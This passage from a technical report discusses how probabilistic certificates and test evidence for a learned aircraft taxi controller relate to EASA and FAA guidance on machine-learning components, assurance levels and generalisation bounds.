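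That last result looks paradoxical, since the assessor has more evidence than at the start. It arises because the 90 percent belief in the design goal applies only to the first city. For the second city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the first. An assessor who can justify the original belief for the second city should state it directly.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, include such a belief for both settings. In their example, a vehicle operates first in winter and then in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of driving in winter and 9 percent in summer, so they set their confidence that summer is no worse at 0.9. About 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones. An airport operator could use the same argument to apply winter taxi records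 to summer, but not to apply summer records to winter.

Assessors can use the same method to apply earlier evidence to a retrained controller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to use the same version of the software, but Zhao and colleagues allow evidence from an earlier version if the assessor can state a confidence that the new one is no worse. For a retrained taxi network, a new certificate could help to justify that confidence, but only for the errors that the certificate's model includes.

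## What aviation regulators ask of learned components

Neither EASA nor the FAA requires a certified probability for a learned controller, and neither has published a rule under which one would be enough. Under EASA's guidance, such a probability could serve as a conservative estimate of how often a learned component fails, but for now only where the component's worst effect is classed as major or less severe. The FAA decides project by project.

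### EASA's concept papers

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. It sets objectives for applicants and, for many of these objectives, lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods that could satisfy them. Issue 02 is not law, but EASA can make such material binding in a particular project through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design with novel features. EASA was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects this way by the time of its 2023 AI roadmap.

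The levels in the title describe how much a person hands over to the machine. At Level 1, the system assists someone who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide and act by itself, but the person can intervene every time. The taxi controller would be at Level 2 if a pilot watches the steering and can override it. It would be at Level 3, which Issue 02 does not yet cover, if there were little or no human oversight. The use cases in Issue 02 include an automatic taxi system from Boeing.

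Whether Issue 02 applies also depends on how the controller was trained. It covers networks trained on labelled images, such as TaxiNet, but not controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. EASA (2026) added that technique only in Proposed Issue 03, the draft of the next concept paper.

### A failure probability for a network

EASA follows the usual practice of not assigning failure probabilities to conventional airborne software. For learned components, it expects the applicant to choose performance metrics from which the probability of each relevant failure mode can be estimated. Under means of compliance SA-01-7, these metrics should give a conservative estimate whenever the safety assessment has to be quantitative. A learned steering network may therefore need an estimated failure probability even though a hand-written steering program does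 not.

EASA also outlines how to estimate a failure probability from a network's test performance. The applicant lists the ways the network can fail, picks a metric for each, and measures it on test data. Because performance in service may be worse than in development, the applicant adds a margin, converts the result into a failure probability, and works out how later processing changes that probability.

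Suppose the network in Pai's braking alert misses 10 percent of the test images, and the margin for sampling error is 1.2 percentage points. The assessment then uses a miss rate of 0.112 per image. If the misses are independent, combining 12 images gives a probability of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, which is half of Pai's objective.

A certified probability does not fit this procedure neatly, because EASA's metrics come from running the network on a test data set, whereas the certificate's figure comes from a proof about a model of the whole loop. An applicant would need EASA to agree that the figure can serve the same purpose. In its favour, a proved upper bound is conservative by construction, at least within its model. EASA also warns that the usual error measures are averages over all inputs. The taxi certificate holds for every starting state in its set, so it does not average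 over starting states, though it still averages over the disturbances.

The closest match to model doubt in EASA's guidance is its distinction between aleatory uncertainty, the randomness in data such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Applicants should assess how aleatory uncertainty affects the whole system, and a closed-loop certificate does this when it bounds how often noise in the camera image takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Model doubt is mostly epistemic, and EASA handles that kind through objectives for the data and the learning process, without asking for a probability like d. An assessor who puts d at 0.01 and adds it to the certified figure would be going beyond Issue 02.

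EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation, and it refers readers to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues.

### The limit on severity

The largest obstacle for the taxi controller is its development assurance level. The level depends on the severity of the failure condition, with A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items. It cites limited experience with the guidance and a lack of means of compliance for some of the harder objectives at those levels.

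The unsafe sets for the taxi controller fall on both sides of this line. Drifting 1.5 m from the centreline was a minor condition and putting a wheel off the pavement was a major one, so a controller that could do nothing worse would be at level C or D. But the controller might also steer the aircraft into an obstacle and kill several people. Unless something else prevents that, it belongs at level A, and EASA would not accept it even with a certified failure probability of 10⁻¹².

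An independent monitor is the natural remedy, since existing guidelines can allow a level C main channel beside a level A monitor. However, Issue 02 rules out any reduction of the assurance level "for items within AI/ML constituents". An AI/ML constituent is EASA's term for the part of a system that holds the learned model and the processing around it. Read narrowly, the restriction only stops an applicant from giving the model a lower level than its constituent. The team could then assign level C to the whole constituent and level A to a conventional monitor outside it. On a stricter reading, monitoring a learned item cannot lower its required level, so the taxi network would stay at level A. EASA says that different constituents of one system may have different levels, which favours the narrow reading, but a team should still settle the point with the agency before designing the architecture.

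The severity limit also removes much of the need to show extremely small failure probabilities. A level C component contributes to failure conditions with a limit of 10⁻⁵, and logarithmic certificates have reached 10⁻⁶ on small systems. For the learned components EASA is now willing to consider, a certificate combined with test evidence from a few thousand flights might therefore plausibly support the required probability.

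### Generalisation bounds on real networks

EASA's own preferred route to a guarantee runs through statistical learning theory. EASA's objective LM-04 asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error in service. A bound has the form

probability that the gap is below ε > 1 − δ,

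where the probability is over the random draw of the training data. This is a PAC guarantee, with δ in the role of β, so anyone who uses it in a safety assessment has to allow for δ as well as ε.

One classical bound in Issue 02 uses the VC dimension d_VC, the measure of a model's flexibility that also appears in sample-based certificates. For n training examples,

gap < √[(d_VC × ln(2n/d_VC) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

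The gap could be as large as 0.53 with a VC dimension of 1,000, δ = 0.001 and 11,108 images, the number Păsăreanu and colleagues had for TaxiNet. A network that made no mistakes in training might be wrong on half of all new images. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 million images, or 144 days of recording at ten images a second. With a VC dimension of one million, which is not large for an image network, it would take 124 billion images and nearly 400 years. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which consecutive frames are not.

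EASA studied the problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for flight. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its example. Drawing on the project's report, EASA concludes in Issue 02 that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. It does not rule out tighter bounds becoming practical.

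Their second project, on a network that detects other aircraft, examined what conditions a guarantee must meet before it can count in a safety assessment. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat checking that inputs come from the expected distribution as an essential prerequisite for any guarantee about unseen data. They also require that performance guarantees still hold when the network is moved from the development computers to the aircraft's hardware. Both conditions apply equally to a certificate, because it assumes a noise distribution and a particular set of weights.

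A later project for EASA tested newer bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and reproducing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) reports that some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, and that certain measures used in such bounds get worse as generalisation improves.

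For the taxi problem, this suggests that a useful bound might be possible for a small steering network with a few numerical inputs, but not for the network that interprets the camera image. Certificates have a similar limitation because they need a stand-in for the camera.

EASA also accepts, in principle, a simpler alternative in which the team freezes the network and tests it on separate data. The size and flexibility of the network then no longer matter. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 34,500 independent images are enough to show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the true error rate is at most 0.01 above the measured one. That is less than a millionth of the number the VC bound requires for the larger network. However, the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

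A certificate for the closed loop describes the aircraft's motion, which none of these bounds does, so the two kinds of evidence are more useful together. The test set could supply the error frequencies for the certificate's noise model, with a margin for sampling error, and the certificate could convert them into a probability that the aircraft leaves the pavement.

### What EASA says about formal proof

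In Issue 02, EASA discusses formal methods mainly under robustness, the requirement that a network keep working in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. It calls them a promising means of compliance but considers them limited, in the current state of research, to "local evaluations". A local proof shows that no small change to the pixels of one image can move the output by more than some amount. It doesn't cover other images or the effect on the aircraft.

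A supermartingale certificate is a different kind of proof that covers every state in a region and follows the system through time. *MLEAP* comes closer to covering this kind of proof. Galibert and colleagues describe combining a verified network with probabilistic model checking, which uses cells and dynamic programming to compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching a set of states. This is essentially the interval-cell method for certifying a controller. They rate formal methods as suitable for determining which states a system can reach, and statistical methods as unsuitable, because the task needs strong guarantees. They also accept that verification can cover the whole input space when it has few dimensions, which is true of the two-variable taxi model but not of the camera image.

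The report warns, however, that formal methods are still difficult to apply to large networks and that most of the tools are academic. It also carries a disclaimer that it expresses its contractors' opinion and does not commit EASA to anything.

In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated where formal methods could help assure systems with learned components, especially neural networks. So a certificate would be a somewhat familiar form of evidence to EASA's specialists, but applicants lack an agreed procedure. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain, the set of conditions a learned component is built for.

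### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The notice of proposed amendment (NPA), a draft rule open for comment, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It responds to the part of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no failure probabilities. The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as independent of specific technologies and concerned with transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

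Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, had not appeared either, although Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had given 2026 as the planned year. The second proposal may matter more to someone with a certified probability, because the limits of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ belong to the rules for particular kinds of aircraft. How a learned component's figure counts against those limits will probably depend on how EASA connects its AI framework to those rules.

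EASA published proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 (where the human may be remote or absent). The addition of reinforcement learning helps research on certificates most, because many of the neural controllers in that research were trained with it.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an account of the draft's opening chapters, describes the draft's approach as bounding and managing uncertainty, since nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. A certificate suits that aim well because it gives an explicit bound, under stated conditions, on what the controller does inside a declared region.

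The same account describes a proposal that would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one if an applicant demonstrates a net safety benefit, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A controller whose worst effect was hazardous might then move from level B to level C. A loose certificate would not help to show the benefit. To prove that the controller leaves the taxiway less often than human pilots do, the team would need a failure bound below the pilots' rate, and the certified bound of 0.45 per flight is far above that rate.

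EASA also proposes to give credit for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. For the taxi team, this would mean recording the network's position estimates while the pilot steers. These records could show whether the errors match the certificate's noise distribution. They would provide weaker evidence about the closed loop, because the network would not be steering, and the camera would rarely record the views that follow a steering mistake if the pilot stays near the centreline.

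At Level 3, EASA would allow an independent oversight system to replace the human overseer. This system would function much like the monitor in runtime assurance, so the calculation of rescues per flight would also apply to a taxiing aircraft with nobody on board.

### The FAA's project-by-project route

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans, but has no list of objectives comparable to the one in Issue 02. Its central distinction is between learned AI, which stays fixed after training, and learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Developers can assure a learned system before release and treat each update as a new version, while a learning system needs assurance for as long as it operates.

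A certificate's proof holds for only one set of weights, so it covers components that have finished learning but not ones that keep learning. If the taxi network adjusted itself after each flight, the team would have to prove the certificate's conditions again before the next taxi. EASA is currently stricter and does not accept systems that learn in service.

The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and build experience. Meanwhile, an applicant must agree with the agency on how a particular design will show compliance. The roadmap doesn't rule out certificates, so the taxi team can propose one. But the team can't know in advance what the FAA will accept, and agreement on one project doesn't bind the agency on the next. The FAA's circular on system safety also makes the argument harder, because its probabilities may not apply to a neural network.

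American researchers have studied more severe failures than EASA will consider. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues worked through a level A safety case for their hypothetical runway alignment system that did not rely on a failure probability for the network. Their work shows what a level A application might contain, but no regulator has approved the system.

The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. They had aimed to publish it in 2026. EASA intends to draw on this work to complete its means of compliance. A shared standard would matter most to applicants who want approval in both Europe and the United States, because they may now have to make the same argument in two forms.

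EASA and the FAA differ mainly in how much guidance they have published. EASA's guidance shows where a network's failure probability would enter the safety assessment and which applications the agency will refuse for now. The FAA has published neither a comparable limit on the use of learned components nor a method for assigning them a failure probability. Both regulators start with less critical uses, and both would examine the certificate's assumptions along with its result.

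### Using the taxi certificate today

If the taxi team applied to EASA now, it should not offer the certified 0.99 as evidence that the controller meets a safety target, because the failure bound, converted to a full taxi, is 45,000 times the limit for a major failure condition. The proof can still contribute to several objectives in Issue 02.

| What EASA asks for | What the certificate can contribute | What it leaves open |
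|---|---|---|
| Effects of random noise on the system | A bound on how often the modelled noise leads to an excursion | Whether the real noise matches the model |
| A conservative probability for each failure mode | An upper limit for wrong steering commands | The limit is too high, and loss of steering needs a separate analysis |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | A proof for all states in the model | Snow, fog and other images that the camera's stand-in does not produce |
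| No loss of performance when the model moves to the aircraft | A new check of the proof on the converted network | Differences in arithmetic between the verifier and the aircraft's computer |
| Evidence in service that design assumptions hold | A list of assumptions to monitor | Errors too rare to appear in the records |

The fourth row could save the team some work. Developers often compress a network or change its number format before installing it, and EASA expects them to assess the effect on its behaviour. With a certificate, the team can keep the same function V and rerun the verifier on the converted network. If the conditions still hold, the certified probability does too. Checking a certificate is often much quicker than searching for one, and took 48 seconds in the pendulum example from Neustroev and colleagues.

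The last row turns the certificate's assumptions into something an airline can measure. Suppose the noise model allows position errors above 2 m in at most one image in a million. At ten images a second, a ten-minute taxi produces 6,000 images, so 100 aircraft each making five flights a day would produce 3 million images a day. There should be no more than about three such errors a day on average. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would be about 30 on the first day. The records would need to include an independent measurement of position. EASA expects the applicant to choose the thresholds and evaluation periods beforehand.

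This works for assumptions that a major failure condition might need, but not for the assumption behind a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which was that the disturbance exceeds its limit with a probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. At that probability and 3 million images a day, one such event would occur in the same fleet about every 33,000 years on average.

The team would also have to justify the software that produced the proof. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, explains when an AI-based tool should be qualified, or shown to be trustworthy enough for its purpose. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check. By that logic, the learner that trains V might not need qualification,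 because the verifier checks everything it produces. The verifier itself would need it unless a second program checked its result. This is a good reason to store the proof in a form that another team's software can read.

If the team strengthened its certificate to prove a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight and completed about 3,700 test flights without an excursion, its estimated failure probability would be within the controller's budget for a wheel leaving the pavement, assuming 1 percent doubt about the model. The team could present that figure to EASA as its conservative estimate under SA-01-7, with the test flights as evidence that the model is adequate. It would still need a conventional monitor or another barrier to keep the network's mistakes from causing a collision.
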